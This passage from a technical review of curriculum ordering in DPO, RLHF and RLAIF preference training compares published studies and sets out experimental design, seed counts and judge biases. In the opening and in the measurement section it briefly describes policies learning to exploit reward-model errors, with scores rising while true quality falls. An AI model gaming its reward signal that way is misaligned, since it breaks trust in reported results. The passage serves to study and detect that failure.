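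They also tested where each round's policy should start, and restarting from the supervised fine-tuned model was the most robust choice. When the policy continued from the previous round, it learned to exploit flaws in the reward model during the second round and never recovered. A staged curriculum runs this risk because it must continue from the previous policy. If every round restarts and trains on all the data so far, prompts can be ordered from easy to hard only within a round.

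The models in these experiments were tiny. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 million to 160 million, and a larger reward model simulated human raters. The safest lesson is to keep all old comparisons for training the reward model.

Old pairs are less suitable for DPO training, especially after an update to the reference model has restored their full weight. Reusing old prompts with newly sampled responses is better. No published experiment establishes what share of each DPO round these prompts should make up. A quarter is a reasonable first setting, to compare with a run that uses none.

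### How to detect forgetting

Before training, the developer should set aside about 200 prompts that the starting model handles well and keep them out of the training data. Prompts picked for their high scores will score lower the next time partly because their first scores were lucky, and this drop looks like forgetting. To avoid this, the developer should pick the prompts using one set of sampled responses and measure the starting score using another.

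After each round, the policy answers these prompts again and the same judge scores them. If the tasks have checkable answers and the policy starts at 95% correct, the standard error on 200 prompts is about 1.5 points, so a drop of two or three points may be chance, but a drop of ten is not. A second run with the same refresh and reference updates but randomly chosen prompts shows whether the ordering caused the drop. If something else caused it, both runs will decline.

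The developer should wait for a second measurement before changing the schedule, because one bad checkpoint is weak evidence. In Li's static run, 22% of responses contained no answer at step 69, shortly after the four-number puzzles entered training, but only 2.9% lacked one by step 100.

If the decline persists, the next round should include more easy prompts with newly sampled responses. If scores on the 200 prompts recover, the policy had too little training on easy prompts. If they don't, the policy has probably drifted too far from its starting point, and the developer should resume from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate or a fixed reference.

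## Ordering pairs when training a reward model

In iterative RLHF, a reward model trained on its own preference pairs usually scores each new batch of responses. Developers can sort those pairs from easy to hard too. The effect of order is easier to isolate here than in DPO, because there is no reference model to move and the responses usually stay the same throughout training. But the order can change the spread of the reward model's scores, which affects how far the policy later moves.

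### Training without a reference model

A reward model with parameters $\phi$ learns from the difference $d$ between its scores for the two responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(d)\big], \qquad d = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

Each pair's gradient weight is $\sigma(-d)$. As in DPO, it starts near 0.5 for most pairs and falls as the difference $d$ grows. In DPO, replacing the reference model could raise the weight again, but reward model training has no reference model. Easy pairs at the start of a curriculum therefore soon contribute little to the gradient.

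The loss has no $\beta$, so the labels set the scale of the scores. If annotators prefer the chosen response with probability $p$, the loss is lowest when the score difference is $d = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If the labels for some type of pair never disagree, the loss keeps falling as $d$ grows, so training keeps pushing those scores apart.

The scale matters because reinforcement learning moves the policy toward $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$. Doubling every score is equivalent to halving $\beta$, so two reward models that rank all responses identically can produce different policies. An order that spreads the scores out more acts like a lower $\beta$, as a moved reference does in DPO. Some training code rescales rewards, which removes this effect.

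### How errors reach the policy

A wrong label affects the policy directly in DPO, but in RLHF it first distorts the reward model's scores. Reinforcement learning then searches for high-scoring responses, including those that the reward model overrates. If a response's score is too high by $\epsilon$, the ideal policy raises its probability relative to correctly scored responses by a factor of $e^{\epsilon/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and an error of 0.3, that factor is about 20.

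A toy model shows how accuracy on pairs relates to the policy's real improvement. Suppose that, across responses to a prompt, true quality and scoring errors are independent and normally distributed. If the reward model ranks a share $a$ of random pairs correctly, the correlation between its scores and true quality is

$$\rho = \sin\big(\pi(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

For a given KL divergence from the reference model, the policy's true quality then rises $\rho$ times as much as it would with a perfect reward model. The reward model's score rises $1/\rho^2$ times as much as true quality does. At 71% accuracy, the policy gets 61% of the possible gain and the score overstates that gain by a factor of 2.7. At 77% accuracy, it gets 75% of the possible gain and the factor is 1.8. In practice, errors tend to grow as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data, so true quality can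 eventually fall while the score keeps rising.

### How Curriculum-RLAIF builds its pairs

The most detailed experiment on ordering reward-model data is in *Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025; final version in Findings of ACL, July 2026). In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model, rather than a person, labels the pairs.

They started with a summarization dataset in which human annotators had rated their confidence in each choice. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the annotators less often when the annotators' confidence was low, and a reward model trained on AI labels also did worse on those pairs.

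Instead of scoring existing pairs for difficulty, their method makes pairs of known difficulty. It samples some responses normally and others with an added instruction to answer well or badly. Training has four stages, each with a quarter of the data:

1. A deliberately good response against a deliberately bad one.
2. A normal response against a deliberately bad one.
3. A deliberately good response against a normal one.
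4. Two normal responses, with Llama 3.3 70B choosing the better one.

In the first three stages, the instructions determine the label, so only the last quarter needs an AI judge. The instructions don't always work. When GPT-4o checked stages 2 and 3, it preferred the supposedly worse response in 11% to 15% of pairs for Gemma 2B, the smallest model, and in 1% to 3% for Qwen2.5 32B, the largest.

### Results for the reward model and the policy

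Lin and colleagues compared their method with three baselines that use no curriculum and the same number of pairs. Constitutional AI and conventional RLAIF both train on normal responses, but conventional RLAIF labels them more carefully, using step-by-step reasoning and presenting each pair in both orders. RLCD trains only on deliberately good and bad responses. The table gives the percentage of human-labelled pairs that each reward model ranked correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

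| Method | Gemma 2B, harmlessness | Gemma 2B, helpfulness | Gemma 2B, summaries | Llama 3 8B, harmlessness | Llama 3 8B, helpfulness | Llama 3 8B, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | 55 | 58 | 67 | 57 | 62 | 70 |
| RLCD | 61 | 67 | 72 | 65 | 77 | 78 |
| Conventional RLAIF | 59 | 69 | 71 | 71 | 76 | 82 |
| Curriculum-RLAIF | 68 | 72 | 79 | 77 | 81 | 89 |

Curriculum-RLAIF was 3 to 9 points more accurate than conventional RLAIF, and the gain was largest on pairs where the human annotators had been least confident. The two methods differ in both the pairs and their order, so it is unclear from the accuracy figures which of the two helped.

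Lin and colleagues then trained a policy against each reward model with PPO and had GPT-4o compare 1,000 responses from each policy with the base model's. The least accurate reward model in the table was right 55% of the time, but GPT-4o preferred the base model's response over the resulting policy's only 21% of the time. Ranking the four methods by accuracy gave nearly the same order as ranking them by win rate, but accuracy poorly predicted how high the win rates would be. One likely reason is that a weak but consistent signal adds up over many updates.

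### Separating the pairs from their order

The paper includes enough variants to separate the effects of the two changes on the policy results. The table shows win rates averaged over the three tasks. "Normal pairs" are pairs of normal responses, as in stage 4, and "mixed pairs" include all four kinds.

| Pairs | Order | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 32B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No curriculum | 83.0 | 87.7 | 91.3 | 87.3 |
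| Normal | Sorted by an outside reward model | 87.0 | 87.0 | 91.3 | 88.4 |
| Normal | Sorted by the reward model in training | 87.7 | 90.0 | 93.0 | 90.2 |
| Mixed | Stages reversed, hard to easy | 79.3 | 81.0 | 89.0 | 83.1 |
| Mixed | Stages in shuffled order | 84.0 | 86.0 | 89.7 | 86.6 |
| Mixed | Sorted by the reward model in training | 90.7 | 93.0 | 94.7 | 92.8 |
| Mixed | Four stages, easy to hard | 91.0 | 93.3 | 96.0 | 93.4 |

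The first three rows use the same kind of pairs, so they come closest to testing order alone. Sorting by an outside reward model's scores raised the mean win rate by 1.1 points, with no gain on the two larger models. Sorting by the scores of the reward model being trained raised it by 2.9 points. Before each stage, that method rescored the remaining pairs with the current model and took the quarter with the largest score gaps.

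With the same sorting method, mixed pairs scored 2.6 points higher than normal ones, whether the reward model in training or the outside model did the sorting. About half of the 6.1-point gain over conventional RLAIF therefore comes from sorting, and most of the rest comes from the pairs. Defining the stages by how the pairs were constructed adds less than a point over sorting by score, but it needs no extra scoring passes.

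The paper argues for ordering from a comparison with a much larger effect, in which easy-to-hard stages beat shuffled stages by 6.9 points with the same mixed pairs. But shuffling the stages is a poor substitute for random order, because each stage still contains only one kind of pair. If the last stage happens to contain the deliberately good and bad responses, the reward model finishes training on pairs that teach it little about comparing responses of similar quality. The proper baseline would mix all four kinds of pair in every batch, but the paper doesn't report such a run. It also gives no standard deviations for the variants with changed stage order.

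The last stage contains two normal responses from the base model, which resemble what the policy writes when reinforcement learning begins. Finishing on them may help because they match the text the reward model will have to score, regardless of their difficulty. This explains the poor result of the reversed order as well as difficulty does. Shuffling the first three stages and keeping the fourth last would separate the two explanations.

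Another variant started with only deliberately good and bad responses and gradually replaced them with normal pairs. It averaged 88.2%, less than a point above conventional RLAIF. Moving from easy to hard was not enough to produce a large gain in this variant, so the intermediate pairs seem to matter. The stage 3 pairs may be especially useful because they cover responses better than the base model's usual ones, and reinforcement learning moves the policy toward such responses.

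All methods used the same PPO settings, taken from earlier work on RLCD. If the training code didn't rescale rewards, some of the differences between methods could come from the spread of the reward scores. Three quarters of the mixed pairs have labels set by instruction, which should push the scores further apart than noisy labels would. Comparing the policies at equal KL divergence would settle whether the spread matters.

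Conventional RLAIF also lowered MMLU scores by about 1.5 points, while Curriculum-RLAIF kept them at or above the base model's level. Lin and colleagues suggest that starting with easy pairs stops noisy early updates from overwriting general knowledge. But the pairs train the reward model, a separate network from the policy, so their order can affect the policy's knowledge only through the finished reward model's scores.

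### Reward models that write out their judgments

Two other experiments tested the effect of order on generative reward models, which are language models that write an explanation and then a verdict. Both used supervised fine-tuning on correct judgments instead of the loss on score differences, so they provide less evidence about the gradient weights above. But they kept the training examples the same, or nearly the same.

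Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *mR3*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 100,000 judging tasks in 72 languages. An example counted as easy if a weaker model judged it correctly in most of five attempts, with length as a tiebreaker. They tried six orders with five seeds each and averaged the results over seven benchmarks:

| Order | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 79.63 |
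| Random | 81.66 |
| Easy to hard | 82.09 |
| Hard to easy | 81.58 |
| English first | 81.71 |
| English first, then easy to hard | 80.25 |
| English first, then hard to easy | 81.58 |

Easy-to-hard order beat random order by 0.43 points, while training itself added 2 points. It did better on six of the seven benchmarks and worse on the seventh, a safety test. This small difference is probably real if the five seeds are separate training runs. Combining easy-to-hard order with English-first order scored 1.4 points below random, a larger difference than the best order's gain. The dataset leaves out examples that the weaker model always got right, which narrows the range of difficulty and may have reduced the benefit.

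In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter evaluator on batches of 50,000 examples. The model attempted each example four times, and they kept one correct judgment per example and discarded examples with none. They then trained on the batch in order, from examples with four correct attempts to those with one. They repeated the process with the updated model, so the difficulty scores were never more than one batch out of date.

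Compared with shuffling each batch, sorting slightly lowered accuracy at choosing the better of two responses but greatly improved the model's ability to find the faulty step in a mathematical solution. Preference training relies on the first task, so this result shows no benefit from sorting for that purpose. The gain on the second task suggests that order may help more when a judgment takes several steps.

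Xu and colleagues also found that a better evaluator produces a better policy. When their 20-billion-parameter evaluator checked answers during GRPO training, the policy's average score on six tests was 45.2, about 14% higher than with simple string matching. They did not train a policy with an evaluator trained on unsorted data, so the gain shows the value of a good evaluator but not whether the ordering contributed to it.

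### What to measure

**Accuracy by score-gap band.** Overall accuracy can hide a curriculum that improves easy pairs and damages close ones, or the reverse. The developer should hold out pairs of ordinary responses from the base policy and group them by score gap, using an outside judge so that both reward models are tested on the same groups. With 500 pairs per band, the number Lin and colleagues used for each confidence level, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 2 points. Label errors also limit the accuracy any model can reach. If the labels in the closest band are right 62% of the time, a perfect reward model will score 62% there.

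**Calibration on close pairs.** When two scores differ by 2, the reward model is predicting that people will prefer the higher-scoring response 88% of the time. If they prefer it only 62% of the time, the difference should be 0.5, and reinforcement learning will reward that response's advantage four times as strongly as it should. The developer can check for this by grouping close pairs by predicted probability and comparing each group's prediction with the judges' actual choices. Dividing all scores by a constant fitted on held-out pairs fixes general overconfidence, but not a model that is overconfident on close pairs and accurate on easy ones.

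To compare how two pair orders affect true quality after optimisation, the developer should train a policy against each reward model, save checkpoints, and take three measurements at each one. These are the policy's KL divergence from the starting model, its average score from the reward model, and its quality according to people or a judge that had no part in labelling the pairs. Comparing the two policies at equal KL removes the effect of score scale. If the reward model's score keeps rising while the independent rating falls, the policy is exploiting the reward model's errors. The better order delays this fall or lets the independent rating peak higher before it.

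Both the reward model and the policy should be trained with several seeds. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, win rates had standard deviations of 1 to 4 points per task over five runs, about the size of the gain from sorting normal pairs. Policy training takes the most compute, so a developer can first compare the reward models' accuracy in each band and their calibration. If two orders match on both, to within the variation between seeds, the policies will probably not differ much either.

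## Comparing a curriculum with random order

Developers usually test a curriculum by comparing it with ordinary shuffled training. The two differ in more than order, so a gain doesn't prove that the order helped. Researchers working on image classifiers met this problem first, and their solution also applies to preference data.

### What happened with image classifiers

Hacohen and Weinshall (2019), in *On the Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks*, ranked images by difficulty and trained networks on easy images first, gradually adding harder ones. These networks learned faster and ended up more accurate than networks that saw images in random order.

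*When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2021) tested how much of such a gain comes from the order itself. It compared thousands of orderings, some easy to hard, some hard to easy and some random. In all three kinds, the pool of training images grew over time. On standard benchmarks, the random orderings did as well as the other two kinds or better, so any benefit came from the growing pool and not from ordering by difficulty.

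Easy-to-hard order did help when training was cut short or some of the labels were corrupted, but hard-to-easy order did not.

Preference training resembles both of those conditions, since DPO runs usually make only a few passes through the data and labels on nearly tied pairs are unreliable. The 2021 results are therefore a reason to expect some gain from easy-to-hard order in DPO. But the gain under label noise may come simply from using mislabelled images less often, because they look hard and enter the growing pool late. Dropping them might work just as well.

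Other findings from image classification apply less well to DPO and RLHF. Image classifiers have no reference model and usually start from random weights, while a policy has already been through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues found that networks learn examples in a very consistent order even when the data is shuffled. Gao and colleagues found that different models trained with DPO also learned held-out pairs in much the same order. If a policy learns the easy pairs first even when they are in random order, sorting them adds less.

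Work on preference data has mostly built on the earlier, more favorable result. Kumar and colleagues cite Hacohen and Weinshall as evidence that ordering improves final performance, but not the 2021 study. Neither do Pattnaik and colleagues, Dragomir and colleagues, or Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in their paper on *STAGE*, a method for training on many preference criteria.

### Twelve runs that isolate the order

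The full experiment crosses three orders (easy to hard, random stages, hard to easy) with a fixed or moved reference model and with fixed or refreshed responses, which makes twelve combinations. The numbers in the table give the sequence for running them if compute is limited.

| Order | Fixed responses, fixed reference | Fixed responses, moved reference | Refreshed responses, fixed reference | Refreshed responses, moved reference |
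|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random stages | 3 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Easy to hard | 4 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Hard to easy | 6 | 5 | 12 | 11 |

Every run starts from the same policy and divides the same prompts into three equal stages. Each pair belongs to one stage, and every run makes the same number of passes per stage, so the number of gradient steps and the exposure of each pair are equal. A pool that grows from stage to stage would give easy pairs more updates. The learning rate should follow one continuous schedule instead of restarting at each stage.

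If each stage makes one pass over its data, random stages with a fixed reference model and fixed responses are the same as ordinary shuffled DPO, so the table already contains the random-order baseline. With several passes per stage, the two differ because all of a pair's updates fall within a third of the run, so the developer should add ordinary shuffled DPO as a thirteenth run.

Splitting a run into stages can change the result by itself. Pattnaik and colleagues trained Zephyr on the same pairs in the same easy-to-hard order, with the same fixed reference model, both as a single run and as a sequence of three runs. The single run won 74.6% of comparisons on Vicuna and 73.1% on WizardLM, while the sequence won 85.0% and 81.6%. The gap must come from something other than the order or the reference model, such as the number of passes, a learning rate that restarts at each stage, or chance.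 On three of the four tests, the single sorted run also scored below the pooled run in random order.

The pooled run may also have taken three times as many steps. It made three passes over all 15,000 pairs, while each stage of the curriculum seems, from the paper's wording, to have made one pass over its 5,000 pairs.

The refreshed runs can't rank pairs by difficulty in advance, because a pair's score gap is unknown until the policy has generated the responses. Before each stage, the policy can sample five responses to every prompt it hasn't yet trained on, and a judge can score them. The easy-to-hard run then takes the prompts with the largest gaps, the hard-to-easy run takes those with the smallest, and the random run picks prompts at random. Over three stages, the policy samples responses for all the prompts, then two thirds of them, then one third, which is twice as much sampling as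 a run with fixed responses needs. The fixed-response runs should also use responses from the starting policy. Otherwise, the responses in refreshed and fixed runs would differ in which model generated them as well as in how recent they are.

Suppose random stages score 30% with a fixed reference and 33% with a moved one, while easy-to-hard stages score 31% and 36%. Comparing only the 36% with the 30% would attribute all 6 points to the curriculum. Three of those points come from moving the reference, because random stages gain them too. One comes from the order, because it appears even when the reference stays fixed. The other two appear only when easy-to-hard order is combined with a moved reference.

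A developer who can do only two training runs should compare random stages with easy-to-hard stages, using the same fixed set of responses and updating the reference model between stages in both. Many published gains come from curricula that update the reference model, and these two runs differ only in order. Repeating both runs with a fixed reference model would then show how much the updates contribute.

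The hard-to-easy runs are worth doing only if easy-to-hard has already beaten random stages. If hard-to-easy beats them too, the benefit comes from training on groups of similar pairs, and the direction doesn't matter. The runs with refreshed responses come last because they use the most compute and matter mainly to developers who already plan to refresh.

### Tuning each run separately

Using one set of hyperparameters for all twelve runs would be unfair, because the shared $\beta$ can decide which method wins. In the idealised calculation, three stages with a moved reference and $\beta = 0.1$ behave like one run with a fixed reference and $\beta \approx 0.033$. Suppose 0.03 is the best value for ordinary DPO, which has a fixed reference, on some dataset. If every run uses 0.1, the moved-reference runs end up close to the best setting, while the fixed-reference runs are constrained too strongly.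 If every run uses 0.03, the fixed-reference runs have their best setting and the moved-reference runs drift too far.

Each run therefore needs its own search over $\beta$, the learning rate and the number of epochs, with the same number of trials. A reasonable range for $\beta$ is 0.01 to 0.3, which the developer should extend if the best value lies at the edge. Twelve random draws for each of the first four runs make 48 trials. Pang and colleagues report that a full UltraFeedback run takes 40 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, so the 48 trials would take 32 hours.

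Tuning the number of epochs conflicts with keeping gradient steps equal. A developer can address this by trying the same few values, say one, two and three epochs, for every order. Comparing the orders at each value shows the effect of order when training is otherwise identical. A more practical comparison uses each method's own best value, which shows which method gives the best model for the same search effort.

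The curriculum papers offer little direct evidence of how much tuning could improve plain DPO, because they rarely report tuning the baseline, though Gao and colleagues did tune the learning rate for shuffled training. Separately, *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* found that lowering $\beta$ generally helped, up to a point.

A curriculum's measured advantage depends on which random-order baseline it is compared with. In the Zephyr experiments of Pattnaik and colleagues, the best curriculum scored 7.43 on MT-Bench, and the pooled run scored 6.91. Ordinary DPO on one pair per prompt scored 7.08 when the rejected response was the worst of the four and 7.14 when it was the second worst. A public Zephyr model trained with ordinary DPO on about 64,000 prompts scored 7.30. The best curriculum's lead was therefore 0.52 over the pooled run but only 0.13 over the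 public model. On Vicuna, ordinary DPO on best-against-worst pairs won 93.2% of comparisons, more than any curriculum in the paper.

*Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* shows a similar pattern. On Arena-Hard with UltraFeedback data, standard DPO scored 35.2 and the score-gap curriculum scored 38.5. CPO, which changes the loss and needs no reference model, scored 37.8 on data in random order. With five seeds and standard deviations of about one point, 37.8 and 38.5 are too close to tell apart.

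The study's second random-order baseline, pooled DPO, trains on all the pairs and scored only 33.1. If the staged runs also used all the pairs, pooled DPO is the proper baseline for them. Random stages scored 34.5, so staging and moving the reference would then have gained 1.4 points without any ordering by difficulty. They gained nothing over standard DPO.

### Choosing settings on separate data

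Picking settings by their score on the benchmark used in the final report will overstate the result. Suppose 27 settings are equally good, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of the 27 will score about 2 points above the average by luck, which is as large as many of the gains in this literature.

The problem is worse when only the new method is tuned this way. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* tested three grid sizes, three drift thresholds and three amounts of smoothing (how much of the previous cell's data it repeats) on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. In each case, the setting used for the main results scored best on both benchmarks, and the choice changed the Arena-Hard score by up to 2 points.

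Tong and colleagues tried three values for the maximum time their method may spend on one stage. They adopted the best, which averaged 45.23 on the 16 benchmark scores they report, against 42.47 for the worst. Changing this one setting therefore shifted the average by 2.8 points, about half of their lead over the strongest baseline.

It is safer to set aside about 500 prompts before training and use them only for tuning. All pairs that share a prompt should be on the same side of the split. Kumar and colleagues set aside 1,093 pairs this way and removed training pairs whose prompt appeared in the validation or test data, though they used the validation set only to choose the number of stages.

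The measure used for the comparison matters as much as the data. The DPO loss depends on the reference model, so it cannot be used to compare a run that keeps the reference fixed with one that changes it. Accuracy on held-out pairs avoids that problem but can be misleading. In the experiments of Kumar and colleagues, all five methods were within about three points of one another on pair accuracy, and Curri-DPO had the highest accuracy on two of the three models. Yet Curri-DPO gave harmful answers almost twice as often as Staged-Competence. The developer should tune on the quality of sampled responses, which the final test also measures.

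After the search, the developer should retrain the winning setting of each run with new seeds and report only those results, because a setting may have won partly because its seeds were lucky.

### How many seeds it takes

A win rate varies by chance because the benchmark contains a limited number of prompts and because training with another random seed gives a slightly different model.

For the prompts, a win rate of 35% on AlpacaEval 2's 805 instructions has a standard error of

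$$\sqrt{\frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{805}} \approx 0.017$$

or 1.7 points. (The formula treats every comparison as a clear win or loss. AlpacaEval averages the judge's probabilities, so the true error of the raw win rate is somewhat smaller.) The difference between two models would have a standard error of 2.4 points if they answered separate sets of prompts. They answer the same ones, which helps. If the two models' results on each prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the error of the difference falls to 1.7 points.

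For the seeds, let $s$ be the standard deviation between training runs and $\delta$ the gain to detect. A test at the usual 5% significance level that should detect a real gain 80% of the time needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, s^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\, s^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs for each method being compared:

| Spread between seeds | 1-point gain | 2-point gain | 3-point gain |
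|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 point | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 1.5 points | 36 | 9 | 4 |

The formula assumes that the developer already knows the spread. If the developer has to estimate it from the same few runs, small seed counts need to increase by one or two. With a spread of 1 point and a gain of 2 points, the developer would detect the gain only about 65% of the time with four seeds and about 79% with five.

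Published spreads cover this range and go beyond it. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* reports standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.0 points on AlpacaEval 2. Across the three runs on easier prompts by Xiao and colleagues, the standard deviation was 1.3 points for Tulu, 0.4 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 0.3 for Mistral, although each run also drew a different sample of prompts.

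Safety benchmarks can be far noisier. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, Kumar and colleagues found that Qwen3 gave harmful answers 45.9% of the time after shuffled DPO (standard deviation 10.3 points) and 41.2% after sorted DPO (2.9 points). Confirming a gap of that size would take about 41 seeds per method, but the study had three.

With one seed per method and a spread of 1 point across seeds, an experiment can reliably detect only gains of about 4 points or more. Xiao and colleagues' null result for easy-to-hard prompts comes from such an experiment.

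By this standard, *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* has the strongest evidence for an effect of order in DPO. Its score-gap curriculum scored 32.1 on AlpacaEval 2, while its random stages scored 27.8 with the same rule for updating the reference model. The difference is about eight standard errors over five seeds, so chance variation between training runs can't explain it. The 0.5-point difference between its self-paced method and its best fixed path would take about 27 seeds to confirm.

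Training with more seeds doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of prompts, since every trained model answers the same 805. A bootstrap, which recomputes the result on many random resamples of the prompts, estimates that error. Dragomir and colleagues tested their translation results this way, with 10,000 resamples. But a bootstrap over prompts ignores variation between training runs, so a difference can appear significant when another seed would reverse it. A careful comparison therefore needs both a bootstrap and several seeds.

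If the benefit of easy-to-hard order is about the same with a fixed and a moved reference, the developer can average the two comparisons in the twelve-run design and needs only half as many seeds per run. Testing whether the benefit depends on the reference takes twice as many seeds as a single comparison, because it compares two differences that each have their own noise. That means 8 seeds per run for a 2-point effect and 32 for a 1-point effect. The developer should decide before training which comparison matters most, because twelve runs form 66 pairs, and about three of them would look significant at the 5% level even if nothing had any effect.

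### Judges and answer length

In these experiments, a language model can label the pairs, score their difficulty and judge the final models. If the same model does all three, an easy-to-hard run starts with the pairs on which that model's preferences are clearest, and those same preferences then determine the result.

*Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* used GPT-4 for all three on UltraFeedback, but it checked for this bias. When ArmoRM, an open reward model, scored the gaps instead, the best fixed path lost at most half a point on any benchmark. The labels still came from GPT-4, but the random stages used the same labels, so the labels can't explain a difference between the curriculum and random order.

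The study also asked three annotators to compare answers to 300 prompts without knowing which model wrote each answer. They preferred the curriculum model's answer in 58.3% of comparisons and standard DPO's in 27.0%, so the gain over standard DPO is probably not limited to GPT-4's judgment. But the annotators didn't see answers from the random-stage model, so their choices don't isolate the effect of the order.

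In translation, the measured benefit of a curriculum can depend on how the outputs are scored. Dragomir and colleagues sorted pairs by how similar the two translations were, as measured by BLEU, COMET and METEOR, and evaluated the models mainly with BLEU and COMET. With Gemma 2 and ARPO, the curriculum raised BLEU for translation out of English from 35.4 to 36.6. GPT-5.1, which was not used for sorting, scored the same translations at 88.8 without the curriculum and 88.5 with it.

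Even a judge that usually agrees with people can distort the difference between methods. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge the harmful responses, and it disagreed with human annotators on 14 of 200, calling an unsafe response safe in 13 of them. They conclude that their reported improvement is, if anything, too small, which is correct if the judge misses the same share of unsafe responses from every model.

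However, they built the sample from 100 responses that the judge had labeled safe and 100 that it had labeled unsafe. In this sample, 13% of the "safe" responses were in fact unsafe. If this rate holds for every method, the true rate of harmful answers is about 33% for standard DPO and 21.5% for Staged-Competence, an improvement of 11.7 points instead of 13.6. The improvement remains large, but the direction of the bias is uncertain.

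Length is the best-known distortion of win rates, and preference training makes answers longer. In the experiments of Xiao and colleagues, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the average length of Tulu's answers. The model trained on the hardest quarter of prompts wrote answers 29% shorter than the models trained on easier prompts. Its raw win rate was 13.3 points lower, but its length-controlled win rate was only 5.3 points lower. Length therefore accounted for more than half of the gap in raw win rate.

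In their test of easy-to-hard order, the sorted and shuffled runs produced answers of almost exactly the same length, so length does not explain the null result. Every comparison of orders should report average length with the win rate, as theirs does.

To limit these problems, the developer can use one model to score difficulty and another to judge the results, and can show the judge each pair of answers in both orders. Human raters should also compare a few hundred answers from the easy-to-hard and random-stage models.

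### What published studies controlled for

The table lists the main curriculum experiments and the controls each one included. The "Same reference rule" column shows whether a random-order run followed the same reference rule as the curriculum.

| Study | Random-order baseline | Random stages | Reversed order | Same reference rule | Tuning | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattnaik and colleagues | Yes | No | One model | Fixed reference only | None described | Not stated |
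| Kumar and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Fixed reference only | Number of stages | 3 |
| *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, moved | Own method only | 5 |
| Dragomir and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes, fixed | None described | 3 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes, fixed | Share of prompts to drop | 1 |
| Tong and colleagues | All criteria at once | No | No | No | Own method only | 1 |
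| Lin and colleagues | Yes | Stages in shuffled order | Yes | No reference model | Shared settings | 5 |

Pattnaik and colleagues don't state how many seeds they used, but they report that MT-Bench scores varied by 0.02 to 0.04 and that reruns on Vicuna and WizardLM changed at most two results. They don't say whether they retrained the model for each rerun or only judged it again. Judging alone would not capture the variation between training runs.

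None of these studies tuned every method separately, and none combined random stages with a reversed order in DPO. Pattnaik and colleagues tested four of the six combinations with fixed responses, the most of any of these studies, but they tested the reversed order on a different model from the rest.

### Curri-DPO as a baseline

Curri-DPO has become a standard baseline, and three later papers adapted it in different ways. Kumar and colleagues sorted the whole dataset and found their version modestly safer than shuffled DPO. Dragomir and colleagues kept the reference model fixed and found their version mostly worse than shuffled training, although on Llama 3.1 it had higher BLEU scores in both translation directions.

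Tong and colleagues changed Curri-DPO the most when they used it as a baseline. They had no ranked responses, so they used model size as a stand-in for quality. The chosen response always came from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The rejected one came from a model with 0.6 billion parameters in the first stage, 8 billion in the second and 30 billion in the third. Their own method, STAGE, uses reinforcement learning with 15 preference criteria, such as accuracy, candor and creativity. It adds the criteria to the reward one at a time, starting with the hardest, and keeps the earlier ones.

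They trained two policies and averaged 16 benchmark scores for each:

| Method | Qwen3 0.6B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.78 | 52.38 |
| Curri-DPO, adapted | 36.38 | 56.58 |
| Filtered pairs, adapted | 38.58 | 57.01 |
| All criteria at once | 39.32 | 57.59 |
| STAGE | 44.81 | 62.93 |

The adapted Curri-DPO had the highest AlpacaEval score of any method on both policies. On Llama 3, it also beat STAGE on all three general-preference scores, which are the closest to what Curri-DPO was designed to improve. Most of STAGE's lead over Curri-DPO in the average comes from two of the 16 scores, both from OrBench, which tests whether models refuse the right requests. They account for 67% of the lead on Qwen3 and 72% on Llama 3.

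The schedule explains only part of that lead. The two methods also use different training algorithms, PPO and DPO. With Qwen3, the full version of STAGE scored 89 and 64 on the two OrBench tests, and a version without the difficulty order or the rules for when to add a criterion scored 88 and 51. Tong and colleagues list random and reversed orders of the criteria as controls still to run.

The "filtered pairs" baseline scored higher than the full Curri-DPO curriculum on both policies, though the margin on Llama 3 is only 0.4 points and each result comes from a single run. The baseline adapts a method that keeps only pairs whose chosen response is at least as good as the rejected one on every criterion. Too few pairs passed that filter, so Tong and colleagues paired responses from the 235-billion-parameter model with responses from the 0.6-billion-parameter one, the same kind of pairs as in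 the first stage of their Curri-DPO. If the filtered run also trained with DPO, it amounts to a curriculum that stops after the easy stage.

Adapting a method can also break it. Another baseline, which trained on one criterion at a time, lowered Qwen3's average score from 32.78 to 6.63. On yes-or-no classification tasks, where guessing gets about 50%, the trained model scored below 10%. A model that far below chance has probably stopped giving usable answers, so the result is weak evidence about training on one criterion at a time. A baseline that ends up below the untrained model needs more tuning before anyone compares a curriculum with it.
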